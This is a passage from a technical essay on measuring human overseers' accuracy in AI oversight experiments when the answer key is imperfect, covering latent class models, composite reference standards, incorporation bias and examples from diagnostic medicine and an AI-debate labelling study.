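He recommends reporting each model's *J* and the difference between the two values, with intervals, before using shared error rates. Sharing can be unsafe even when this check finds no clear difference. On the mathematics questions, the judges' *J* values for the two models were not clearly different, and the models were nearly tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. But with Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

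An oversight experimenter who corrects two protocols' scores with one error rate makes the same assumption. When protocol A's overseers copied 79 of the key's 100 errors, they scored 80.8%, against 78% for protocol B. Correcting both scores with *e* at 10% gives 88.5% and 85%, so A's false lead grows from 2.8 points to 3.5. The key contained the same errors in both cases, but it distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones less well for A. It marked 97% of A's right verdicts as correct but only 68% of A's wrong verdicts as incorrect, so its *J* was 0.66 for A and 0.80 for B. Correcting each protocol's score with its own rates gives the true accuracies of 75% and 85%.

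If both protocols in an oversight experiment use the same items, one sample of re-marked answers shows how the key's errors affect each protocol's score, so there is no reason to borrow an estimate. Each re-marked answer belongs to the item, so it can be compared with both protocols' verdicts without taking more of the experts' time. Fiedler's calibration labels applied to a particular model's answers, so calibrating for a second model meant collecting more labels.

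### How much re-marking a flawed key can save

Prediction-powered inference still needs some re-marked items, and using the flawed key as well can reduce their number only to a limited extent. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) considered an AI judge whose marks match the true marks at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. They proved that no unbiased method can use such a judge to cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many answers it marks.

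The possible saving in true labels depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks. At best, each true label used with the judge's marks is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) true labels used alone. Under the condition above, ρ² is at most 0.5, so this factor is at most two.

On two-answer items, the key marks a share 1 − *e* of verdicts correctly, so the limit applies once the overseer is at least as accurate as the key. With independent errors and *e* at 10%, using the key's marks can reduce the number of items that need re-marking by a factor of at most 2.3 for an overseer who is right 75% of the time, 1.6 at 90% and 1.3 at 95%. An experimenter scoring the 90% overseer would still have to re-mark about 245 items to match the precision of 400 re-marked verdicts, even with unlimited other items marked by the key.

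Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. With right-or-wrong marks, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities raised the factor slightly, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

The proof doesn't cover tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the limit rises to four. The proof also assumes that experts label a random sample. An experimenter who re-marks every disagreement and only some of the agreements, as in the design described earlier, can save more, because most of the expert time goes to items whose marks are in doubt.

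## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone with latent class models

The earlier corrections needed either a measured error rate or a sample of items with verified answers. A latent class model needs neither. It treats the true answer as unobserved, or "latent", and the key as one more rater who can be wrong. It estimates each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree. If two people who work separately nearly always give the same answer, both are probably right most of the time, and someone who often differs from both is probably less accurate. Walter and Irwig reviewed the medical uses of this method in 1988 and concluded that it can recover error rates without a perfect reference, but only under certain conditions.

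### Three raters, worked by hand

Suppose the key's author, a second expert who doesn't see the key, and the overseer each answer 1,000 items with two possible answers. The two experts agree on 82% of items, and the overseer agrees with each of them on 70%. Suppose also that each rater's accuracy is the same whichever answer is correct, and that the three raters make their errors independently.

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raters with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ agree on a share *P* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) of items. Rescaling makes this easier to work with:

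2*P* − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

Each bracket is a rater's accuracy on a scale where a coin toss gets 0 and perfection gets 1. The three agreement rates become 0.64 for the two experts and 0.40 for the overseer with each expert. To find the overseer's accuracy, multiply the two figures that involve her and divide by the one that doesn't, which cancels the experts:

(0.40 × 0.40) / 0.64 = 0.25 = (2*a* − 1)²

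The square root is 0.5, so *a* is 75%. The same steps for the key's author give (0.64 × 0.40)/0.40 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the author's accuracy is 90%. The second expert's accuracy is also 90%. These calculations recover protocol A's true accuracy and the key's 10% error rate without anyone settling the disputed items.

The negative square roots fit equally well. Raters who were right on 10%, 10% and 25% of items would agree exactly as often, so the analyst has to assume the raters do better than chance.

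With 1,000 items, the overseer's 75% has a margin of error of about three points. Unlike a re-marker, the second expert doesn't have to be more accurate than the key, but her errors must be independent of the key's.

### Why three raters are enough and two are not

If the experimenter shuffles the order of the two options, a rater's accuracy shouldn't depend on which position holds the true answer. When the verdict is "sound" or "faulty", accuracy can depend on which is true. In the earlier software example, the overseer and the tests were both more accurate on sound programs than on faulty ones. If a second, independent set of tests had the same error rates as the first, the sums above would put the overseer's accuracy at 78% instead of 75%. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) criticises an earlier method for the same mistake of multiplying the raters'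 overall error rates, which independence within each class doesn't generally justify.

The full model gives each rater a separate accuracy for each true answer. With three raters, there are seven unknowns: six accuracies and the base rate, which is the share of items whose true answer is "sound". Three raters can give eight patterns of verdicts on an item. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so seven can vary freely, just enough to find the seven unknowns. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the solution, which uses the associations between pairs of raters and among all three, and warns that the formulas have no basis if the errors are not independent.

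With two raters, the model has five unknowns but only three free frequencies. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that a second population can supply the missing frequencies if its base rate differs from the first's and each rater is equally accurate in both populations. The second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its base rate, which brings the totals to six frequencies and six unknowns.

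Here is how it works for the overseer and one set of tests:

| | First set of programs | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer says "sound" | 70% | 85% |
| Tests pass | 56% | 80% |
| Both | 49.2% | 74.4% |

If the two verdicts were unrelated, both would favour 70% × 56% = 39.2% of the first set. The actual share is 10 points higher, and in the second set the excess is 6.4 points. Between the sets, the overseer's "sound" verdicts rise by 15 points and the tests' passes by 24. Dividing each excess by 0.15 × 0.24 gives *A* = 2.78 and *B* = 1.78, and the difference between the two base rates is

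*d* = 1 / √[1 + 2(*A* + *B*) + (*A* − *B*)²] = 0.30

The shrink factor *J* is then 0.15/0.30 = 0.5 for the overseer and 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 for the tests. The base rates add up to 1 + (*A* − *B*)*d* = 1.3, so they are 50% and 80%. The overseer is therefore right on 95% of sound programs and 55% of faulty ones, and the tests are right on 96% and 84%. If both sets had the same base rate, *d* would be zero and the second set would give the same equations as the first.

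An experimenter could change the base rate by planting bugs, but planted bugs may be easier to spot than natural ones, which would violate the assumption of equal accuracy. The method does not help with shuffled two-option items, because the true answer comes first about half the time in any set.

### More raters and more answers

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for any number of raters and answers, motivated by doctors who had assessed the same patients' files. It gives each rater a table of probabilities for each answer they might give, depending on which answer is true. A computer fills in the tables by repeating two steps:

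1. Start with a provisional probability for each possible answer to each item, such as the share of raters who chose it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and calculate the base rates and each rater's table from them.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probabilities. For each possible answer, multiply its base rate by the chance that every rater would have responded as they did if it were true, then scale the results to add up to 1.
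4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the three-rater example, suppose the computer starts from the majority verdict. The overseer matches that verdict on 79% of items, which overstates her accuracy because her vote decides the majority whenever the experts disagree. The next two rounds lower the estimate to 75.8% and then 75.2%, and it converges to 75%.

| Pattern | Items | Chance the overseer is right | Expected correct verdicts |
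|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 610 | 99.6% | 607.5 |
| Experts agree, overseer differs | 210 | 3.6% | 7.5 |
| Experts disagree | 180 | 75% | 135 |
| All items | 1,000 | 75% | 750 |

The procedure can settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so analysts usually run it from many starting points.

A table of error rates for each rater is of little use on multiple-choice questions, because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next. A simpler model gives each rater a single accuracy and assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If raters all tend to pick the same wrong option, the model will count their agreement as evidence that the option is correct.

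### When raters share errors

Suppose instead that the two experts learned from the same textbook. Each is still right on 90% of items, but both are wrong on 5% instead of 1%, so they agree on 90% of items. The overseer's errors are independent of theirs, and she still agrees with each on 70%. The rescaled agreement between the experts rises from 0.64 to 0.80, and the same calculation now gives about 95% for each expert and 72% for the overseer. The experts' shared mistakes raise their own estimated accuracy and lower hers, because the model treats all agreement between them as a sign of accuracy.

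The results are worse when the overseer shares errors with the key. When protocol A's overseers copied 79 of the key's 100 errors, they agreed with it on 80.8% of items. If the second expert's errors are still independent of everyone else's, the model gives these estimates:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 90% | 99.6% |
| Second expert | 90% | 82% |
| Overseer, protocol A | 75% | 81% |

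The only rater who copied nobody loses eight points of estimated accuracy, and the key appears almost flawless. If the overseers had copied 82 errors instead of 79, the key's estimated accuracy would have exceeded 100%, and the analyst would at least have known that something was wrong.

Hard items can cause the same problem without any copying. In the earlier comparison of protocols C and D, most of the key's errors were on hard items. Suppose a second expert has the same error rates as the key, and all errors are independent within the easy items and within the hard items. The model then estimates accuracy at 87.4% for C and 85.0% for D, but the true figures are 83.6% and 85.4%, so it ranks the protocols in the wrong order. Fitting the easy and hard items separately solves this in principle, but on the 200 hard items the experts' rescaled agreement is only 0.04, with a standard error of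 0.07, so dividing by it would give a nearly meaningless result.

*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* points out that if all the raters tend to make the same mistakes, the model overestimates their accuracy. That study compared methods of reading a genetic variant and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors.

### Different explanations for the same agreements

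Data from three raters can't show whether their errors are independent, because the model uses all the data to estimate their accuracies. Each row below exactly fits the textbook example, where the experts agree on 90% of items and the overseer agrees with each expert on 70%. All four rows assume that only the experts share errors.

| Accuracy of each expert | Items on which both experts are wrong | Overseer's accuracy |
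|---|---|---|
| 94.7% (independent errors) | 0.3% | 72.4% |
| 90% | 5% | 75% |
| 80% | 15% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 25% | 100% |

A larger test would not help to choose between these rows because the accuracies are not identifiable, meaning that different values predict exactly the same data.

With at least four raters, an analyst can fit a dependence model, which allows for some shared errors. One common kind gives each item a hidden difficulty that makes several raters more likely to get it wrong. Another assumes that some items are so clear that every rater gets them right, and that raters err independently on the rest. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises using knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones are likely to share errors.

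The choice of dependence model matters because models can fit about equally well and still give different estimates. The best-known warning is Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004). *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that this study and later ones found that different models gave substantially different estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With ten or fewer tests, it was usually very hard to tell statistically which form of dependence was right. Few oversight experiments will have ten separate raters, just as few medical studies have ten tests for the same condition.

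### The campylobacter study

Sometimes fewer tests are enough to rule out a bad model. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues applied five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, to 623 stool samples from two French hospitals (*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, 2018). The tests were bacterial culture, a DNA test and three tests that use antibodies to detect the bacterium's proteins. Culture is the usual reference, but the bacteria are fragile and may die before they can grow.

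The researchers fitted three models. The first assumed independent errors, the second allowed a dependence common to all five tests, and the third allowed a dependence only among the three antibody tests. All five tests were positive in 41 samples. The first model predicted 34.2 such samples, the second 42.4 and the third 40.2. The first two models failed overall checks of fit. The third passed narrowly, but more detailed checks still found unexplained agreement between two pairs of tests.

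The third model estimated that culture detects 82.1% of infections, with a 95% interval of 70.2% to 90.1%. The two best antibody tests had estimated sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2% and specificities of 97.9% and 99.1%. The new tests had all looked less accurate when scored against culture. The estimates barely changed when the researchers left out any one of the antibody tests. The researchers had a biological reason to expect those three tests to err together, which makes the result more believable than if they had only searched for the best-fitting model.

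Accurate tests mostly agree with each other, which leaves little data for checking a model. In this study, all five tests agreed on 90.4% of samples, and 15 of the 32 possible patterns of results never occurred. The standard statistical checks are unreliable when so many patterns are rare, so Asselineau and colleagues compared the model's fit to the real data with its fit to 500 simulated datasets. An oversight experiment with accurate raters would face the same problem.

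They also caution that the hidden classes may not match the condition doctors care about. This is less of a concern for infections, where the bacterium is either present or absent. In an oversight experiment, if the raters all favour confident, well-written answers, the model could sort answers by how convincing they sound.

### Asking one AI model many times

An experimenter short of raters might ask one AI judge the same question several times and treat each reply as a separate rating. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this with seven open-weight models in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. The judges decided whether 250 responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, and human labels served as the ground truth. Each judge rated each response ten times under each of three prompts. The researchers split the responses into an easier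 set of 150 and a harder set of 100, which gave 42 combinations of judge, prompt and set.

The repeated ratings were far from independent. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, *N* ratings carry as much information as

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. On the easier set, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More ratings barely help, since the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

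A latent class model that ignores this correlation greatly overestimates the judge's accuracy. When a judge accepts the same wrong response ten times out of ten, the model treats the ten verdicts as independent evidence and classifies the response as right. The model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, excluded the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 cases. The model also underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates in every case, typically by 31 percentage points.

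Zhang and Martinez instead used a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities vary around one average for right responses and another for wrong ones, and ρ measures how much they vary. On the easier set, the model's intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the rate calculated from human labels in 19 of 21 cases. But the intervals were 53 points wide on average, compared with four for the model without correlation. On the harder set, they contained the human-label rate in only 12 of 21 cases, mostly because some judges did no better than chance without the reference answer.

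Many of these correlations are high enough to bias the improved beta-binomial model too. In simulations where the two error rates added up to 25 points and each item had ten ratings, it underestimated the sum by about 10 points when ρ was 0.75 and by 19 when ρ was 0.90.

The study also proves that four ratings per item are not always enough to determine a judge's accuracy. In its example, one judge accepts 15% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones, with half of the responses right and a ρ of 0.5. Another accepts 38% of wrong responses and rejects 5% of right ones, with a quarter of the responses right and a ρ of 0.71. Both would produce exactly the same pattern of votes, but the first judge is right 87.5% of the time and the second only 70%. With five or more ratings, such coincidences almost disappear in theory, but the simulations show that the estimates can still be poor.

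Human labels for 10% of the items greatly improved the estimates of how many responses were right, although Zhang and Martinez chose those items in a way that made the gain look larger than it would have with a random sample. The labels did not help the model tell which unlabelled responses were right. If an experimenter wants only an overall rate and has a random labelled sample, Zhang and Martinez recommend methods such as prediction-powered inference, which rely on weaker assumptions. They treated the human labels as correct without auditing them, although they found some hard to defend.

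### Grading AI judges without a key

*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) proposes the three-rater calculation as a way to monitor AI systems on tasks that people can't check. Given how often each pattern of verdicts occurs, the equations have two solutions, and Corrada-Emmanuel chooses the one with the higher total accuracy. The method requires that, among items with the same true answer, the raters' errors are uncorrelated, both in pairs and across all three.

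To get close to this, he trained four small neural networks to predict from census records whether a person had a job. Each network used different people's records and different facts about them. In one test with 20,000 records, the published counts for three of the networks give these accuracies:

| Network | True accuracy | Algebraic estimate | Accuracy scored against the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
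| First | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Second | 69.3% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| Third | 70.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% |

The algebra works very well here only because the networks were built to make different mistakes. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that it may be impossible to find three such raters for some tasks.

He also argues that the method's own output can show when it has failed. Accuracy on a finite test is always a fraction, so an answer containing a square root that doesn't simplify to a fraction proves that the errors were not exactly independent. In practice this test is too sensitive to be useful, since one of his own successful tests produced such a root. An impossible answer is a better sign of failure. In his 2023 paper, the method gave an imaginary number for the share of items in one class when three classifiers had correlated errors. But correlated errors can also produce believable answers,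 as they did in the textbook example. A separate approach uses logical consistency checks that don't assume independence.

### Choosing raters for an oversight experiment

An oversight experiment can supply more raters than the overseer and the key, but several of them may depend on the same AI model.

| Possible rater | Does it share the assisting model? |
|---|---|
| The key | Only if that model helped to write or correct it |
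| Outside expert, working blind | No, if she uses no AI |
| Unaided overseer | No |
| Overseer with the assistant, under any protocol | Yes |
| The assistant answering alone | Yes |
| A model from another developer | No, but its errors may still overlap |
| Software tests or another automatic check | Only if that model wrote them |

The overseer, her assistant and a second overseer using the same assistant under another protocol would be a poor choice of three raters for a latent class model. If the first overseer accepts most of the assistant's answers, her agreement with it mainly measures her trust in it.

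When the assistant may have learned from the key's sources, it is safer to replace the key with two outside experts who have different training. Suppose each expert is right on 90% of items and errs independently of the other expert, the overseers and the key. The experts agree with each other on 82% of items, and each agrees with protocol A's overseers on 70%. These rates give the overseers' true accuracy of 75%, even though the overseers copied from the key's textbook. The experimenter can then bring the key back. Its agreement with the two experts puts its accuracy at 90%, so the overseers should match it on 70% of items if their errors are independent of the key's. They actually match it on 80.8%, and the earlier formula *m* = *a* − *e* + 2*r* then gives the correct shared-error rate of 7.9%.

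This takes 2,000 expert answers for a 1,000-item test. Replacing one expert with an unaided overseer who is right on 60% of items would be cheaper but would widen the margin of error on the overseers' accuracy from about three percentage points to eight.

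## Building a better reference from several sources

An experimenter with several sources for the true answers can also combine them into one better key and score the overseer against it as usual. Medical researchers do this with a composite reference standard or an expert panel. The composite standard combines the results of several imperfect tests under a fixed rule, such as "infected if at least two of the three tests are positive". The panel reviews what is known about each patient and decides on a diagnosis.

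In an oversight experiment, the sources used to build the reference should be unlikely to make the same mistakes. The experimenter should fix the rule for combining them before seeing the overseers' verdicts and keep those verdicts out of the reference.

Suppose three experts separately answer 1,000 two-answer items. Each is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 72.9% of items and exactly two on another 24.3%, so the majority is right on 97.2%. Protocol A's overseers, whose true accuracy is 75%, then score

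0.75 × 0.972 + 0.25 × 0.028 = 73.6%

The overseers would score 70% if they were graded against a single expert's answers. The third expert only has to answer the 180 items on which the first two disagree, so the better key takes 2,180 expert answers instead of 3,000.

An experimenter who chooses the rule for building the reference after seeing the scores can pick the most flattering one. Keeping only the items on which all three experts agree removes mostly hard items. In an earlier example, each expert was wrong on 34% of the hardest fifth of items and 4% of the rest. An overseer who is right on 55% of those hard items and 80% of the others has a true accuracy of 75%, but she would score 78% on the unanimous items.

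### When the overseer helps to write the key

If protocol A's overseer replaces the third expert, she loses a mark only when the other two experts agree with each other and not with her. They are both right and she is wrong on 20.25% of items, and they are both wrong and she is right on 0.75%, so she scores 79%, as she did against the majority in the latent class example. The new key is 94.5% accurate, which is lower than the three experts' key, but her score is more than five points higher.

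Incorporation bias arises when the test being evaluated is part of the reference it is scored against, which is why Umemneku Chikere and colleagues define a composite reference standard as one that leaves out the index test. The bias can also be present in a reference that somebody else built. Karch, Koch and colleagues, in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affect diagnostic studies*, discuss biomarkers that are already part of the established composite for a disease. An oversight experiment has the same problem if the answer key's maintainers revised the key using the overseers' AI assistant.

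If an expert panel sees the result of the index test (the test under study) in a patient's file, that result can influence the reference standard. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies, of which only 53 reported whether the panel had seen all the test results. In 32 of these, the researchers withheld at least one result, and in 23 they withheld the index test result. Panels were also small. Of the 63 studies that gave a panel size, 29 used two people, who have no majority when they disagree. Only 29 of the 81 studies explained how they handled disagreements. A later review, *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, covered 318 studies and found a median of three experts per panel. In 31% of those studies, the index test was software, such as an AI system.

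*Eustachian tube dysfunction* describes a more careful use of panels, for a disorder of the passage between the nose and the middle ear. Six specialists formed two panels of three, and both panels assessed 20 of the same patients so that the researchers could check whether the panels agreed. The panels did not see the results of the tests under evaluation, except for tympanometry, a routine ear-pressure test. Seeing those results could make tympanometry look better than the other tests.

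In two of the studies Bertens and colleagues found, the panel decided twice, first without the index test's result and then with it. This would suit oversight experiments, because an overseer sometimes notices something the experts missed. The experimenter could score the overseer against the panel's first decision, then show the panel her reasoning. If the panel changed its mind about an item, the experimenter could send that item to fresh experts.

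### "Positive if any source is positive"

Some composites count a patient as infected if any one test is positive. This rule works well when the tests miss infections but rarely give false positives. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, proposed it for chlamydia, where culture is such a test. They reanalysed data on 324 people who had taken an immunoassay (the index test), a culture and a DNA test.

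| Reference | People counted as infected | Immunoassay's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 20/23 = 87.0% |
| Culture, with the DNA test settling disagreements | 26 | 24/26 = 92.3% |
| Composite: culture or DNA test positive | 29 | 24/29 = 82.8% |

The middle row shows discrepant analysis, which missed the two infections that the DNA test found among people negative on both culture and the immunoassay. The sensitivity depends heavily on this group, and would have been 66.7% if the DNA test had found nine infections there instead of two. Retesting everyone in the group is expensive, so Alonzo and Pepe suggest retesting a random share and weighting the results. With these data, retesting half of the group would increase the standard error of the sensitivity by 15%.

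The rule works less well when the sources give false alarms. Suppose several automatic bug checks each flag 80% of faulty programs and 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent within each class. The last two columns show how often the combined key would be wrong.

| Rule for calling a program faulty | Faulty programs caught | Sound programs passed | Key errors if half are faulty | Key errors if a tenth are faulty |
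|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 80% | 95% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Either of two | 96% | 90.3% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 85.7% | 7.5% | 12.9% |
| Any of five | Over 99.9% | 77.4% | 11.3% | 20.4% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 99.3% | 5.6% | 1.7% |

An extra check can add flags but never remove one. Once the checks have caught nearly all the faulty programs, almost every new flag is a false alarm. If only a tenth of the programs are faulty, even the second check makes the answer key worse.

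Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) analyzed this trade-off algebraically in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*. They conclude that the "any positive" rule is guaranteed to improve on a single test only if every source has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the index test's. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) adds that results can't safely be compared across studies with different disease rates. For example, a perfect overseer graded against the "any of three" key would score 92.5% if half the programs were faulty but 87.1% if a tenth were.

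Schiller and colleagues call for research into more realistic statistical models instead, and the 2018 paper recommends latent class models. Alonzo and Pepe prefer composites, partly because anyone can see what the reference means, whereas a latent class model defines "infected" as whatever best explains the pattern of results. But a composite may be less accurate than the test it is used to judge. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, cite a review of a urine test for pneumonia in which a latent class model estimated that the test was more sensitive than its reference, a composite of cultures.

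The objections to the "any positive" rule apply mainly to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program is faulty. When an item asks which of two shuffled answers is correct, neither answer is the "positive" one, and a majority vote is the natural rule.

### Mistakes that survive a vote

A majority vote removes mistakes that one expert makes alone, but not those that most of the panel share. Suppose three experts all learned from a textbook that is wrong on 5% of items. Each also makes independent mistakes on another 5%, so each is right on 90%. The majority is then wrong on 5.8% of items, compared with 2.8% if all their mistakes were independent. With seven experts, the figures are 5.0% and 0.3%. Replacing one of the three experts with someone who didn't learn from the textbook doesn't correct its errors, because the other two outvote her.

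If the overseers' assistant was trained on the same textbook used to build the key, a more accurate key can give a less accurate score. Suppose protocol A's overseers are right on 75% of items and repeat all of the textbook's errors, but their other errors are independent of the experts' errors.

| Key | Key error rate | Protocol A's score |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 10% | 77.1% |
| Majority of three | 5.8% | 79.6% |
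| Perfect key | 0% | 75% |

The experts' individual mistakes mostly lower the overseers' scores, while mistakes the experts share raise them. With a single expert, the two effects partly cancel. A vote among several experts removes most of the individual mistakes but none of the shared ones, which moves the score further from its true value.

### A composite built from the tests under evaluation

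Luzón-García, Navarro and colleagues (2025) computed both a composite and a latent class result in *Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis* to evaluate three antibody tests for urogenital schistosomiasis, including a new one of their own. They tested 56 migrants in Spain. The usual method, looking for the parasite's eggs in urine under a microscope, found 24 infections but is known to miss some.

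The study's composite counted a patient as infected if microscopy found eggs or if at least two of the three antibody tests were positive. The results of the tests under evaluation therefore helped determine the answers used to score them. The composite counted 35 patients as infected, while the latent class model counted the same 24 that microscopy had found. Some of the specificities below come from the study's counts.

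| Test | Sensitivity: latent class / composite | Specificity: latent class / composite |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid antibody test | 100% / 97.1% | 56% / 81% |
| NovaLisa antibody test | 100% / 88.6% | 72% / 90% |
| New antibody test, on serum | 79.2% / 71.4% | 75% / 90% |

The antibody tests' specificities are much higher under the composite because it reclassified 11 patients as infected based on those same tests. The rapid test was positive for 10 of the 11, so 10 of its 14 apparent false alarms became correct results. Some of these patients may have been infected, since the team examined only one urine sample from each person. But antibodies can remain for years after treatment, so two antibody tests can easily both be positive for someone who is no longer infected.

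The latent class result is hard to believe too, because it implies that microscopy is perfect. Luzón-García and colleagues suggest that the small sample and the number of antibody tests in the model may have affected it. They also acknowledge that using the index tests in the composite could introduce bias, but note that other studies have done the same. A composite of microscopy and a DNA test would have avoided the problem, but the team didn't have enough sample left to run the DNA test.

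### Physicists and an AI debate

Yeadon and colleagues used human and AI sources to build a reference for finding errors in physics solutions, a task close to oversight. Three AI models had written 237 solutions to 79 questions. The reference had to record whether each final answer was correct and which numbered step, if any, first went wrong.

Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions (73%), and the team lacked the resources to cover the rest. Two AI models separately labelled all of them through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 annotated each solution, GPT-5.5 argued against the annotation, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also annotated each solution independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading everything. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels, settling conflicts blind, as described earlier.

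| Question | Agreement between physicists and AI debate |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 95.6% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 79.3% |
| Which step went wrong first, if both named one? | 51.4% (15.1% expected by chance) |

The finished reference has 130 sound solutions, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 that reach the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Those 24 matter most, because an overseer who checks only the answer will miss them all. They also have the least secure labels. The lead author's judgement set the label for 16 of the 24, compared with 42 of the full 237. For the 63 solutions that no physicist labelled, there was no human verdict to compare with the AI's. If physicists had labelled them and disagreed with the AI as often as elsewhere, there would have been about 13 more disputes over whether a solution contained an error.

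Eight other AI models then acted as overseers. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions they caught and the share of sound ones they passed) rose from 64% to 80% when they saw the correct final answer. They caught 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions with wrong answers. They caught 8 points fewer of the 24 faulty solutions with right answers, with an interval from 20 fewer to 3 more, so the correct answer did not clearly help them check the reasoning.

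The overseers named the exact faulty step in 26% of faulty solutions without the answer and 38% with it. Their score also improved with the answer, from 38% to 63%, on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI debate and the final reference had all chosen the same step. Doubtful labels probably lower the scores on the full set, although the errors in these 19 may also have been more obvious.

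### Giving an AI a vote

The AI debate gave Yeadon and colleagues a label for every solution, which they couldn't have afforded using physicists alone. It could also catch mistakes that physicists tend to miss. The main risk is indirect incorporation bias, which arises when an AI that helps to write the reference also helps the overseers, or resembles a model that does.

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 1,000 items. Protocol A's overseers use the AI and repeat 79 of its 100 errors, while protocol B's overseers make errors that are independent of the AI's. As before, the overseers' true accuracy is 75% under protocol A and 85% under protocol B. The human experts are each right on 90% of the items, and their errors are independent.

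| Who decides the key | Protocol A | Protocol B | B's measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 80.8% | 78.0% | −2.8 points |
| Majority of two experts and the AI | 75.5% | 83.0% | +7.5 points |
| Majority of three experts | 73.6% | 83.0% | +9.4 points |

When two experts vote alongside the AI, its errors no longer reverse the ranking, but they still reduce B's lead by about two points. Using the AI only as a tie-breaker gives the same result, since its vote in a panel of three matters only when the experts disagree. A simulation in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed a similar pattern with medical tests. An imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not.

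Yeadon and colleagues sensibly kept Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 out of the group of overseers, but the separation wasn't complete. GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions it helped to label. The lead author also consulted newer AI models while settling conflicts, including, by accident, Claude Fable 5 on about three solutions. Fable 5 was one of the eight overseers and had the highest balanced accuracy without the answer. Leaving it out didn't change the main findings, but its score may have benefited if it makes some of the same mistakes as Opus 4.8, which comes from the same developer.

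An AI that contributes to a new reference also shouldn't see the old key. When Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the overseers a sound solution along with a wrong answer described as correct, the overseers flagged errors 58 percentage points more often than when they saw the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a particular step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. An AI annotator working from a wrong key could likewise report a specific error that doesn't exist, which might persuade an adjudicator more than a bare disagreement would.

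## Scoring against probabilities and partial answers

When a panel votes, a single-answer key records only the winning answer. An item on which ten experts all agreed then looks the same as one on which they split seven to three. A soft label preserves this difference by giving each possible answer a probability, which for the split item would be 0.7 and 0.3.

Suppose ten lawyers judge whether a contract clause is enforceable, and seven say yes. Three different situations could produce this split. Some of the lawyers, either the three or the seven, may have misread the statute. The question then has one right answer, and only that answer should get credit. Or the question may not say which state's law applies, so both answers are defensible and either should get credit. Or the contract may be missing a page, so nobody can settle the matter from the material supplied. The best response is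 then a probability, and the experimenter should ask the overseer for one.

### Ambiguity or error?

These situations are hard to tell apart in skin diagnosis. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), dermatologists each ranked up to three possible diagnoses. The researchers weighted these 1, 1/2 and 1/3, added the weights for each diagnosis across dermatologists, and scaled the totals to sum to 1. Two panels of three dermatologists gave the same leading diagnosis in 71% of cases, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists.

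Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied a dataset with labels of this kind. They distinguish annotation uncertainty, which comes from having a few fallible annotators, from inherent uncertainty, which remains however many people look at the case. They showed two US dermatologists some of the cases with the least certain labels. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. This exercise was small and informal, but it suggests that re-marking would not have settled most of those cases.

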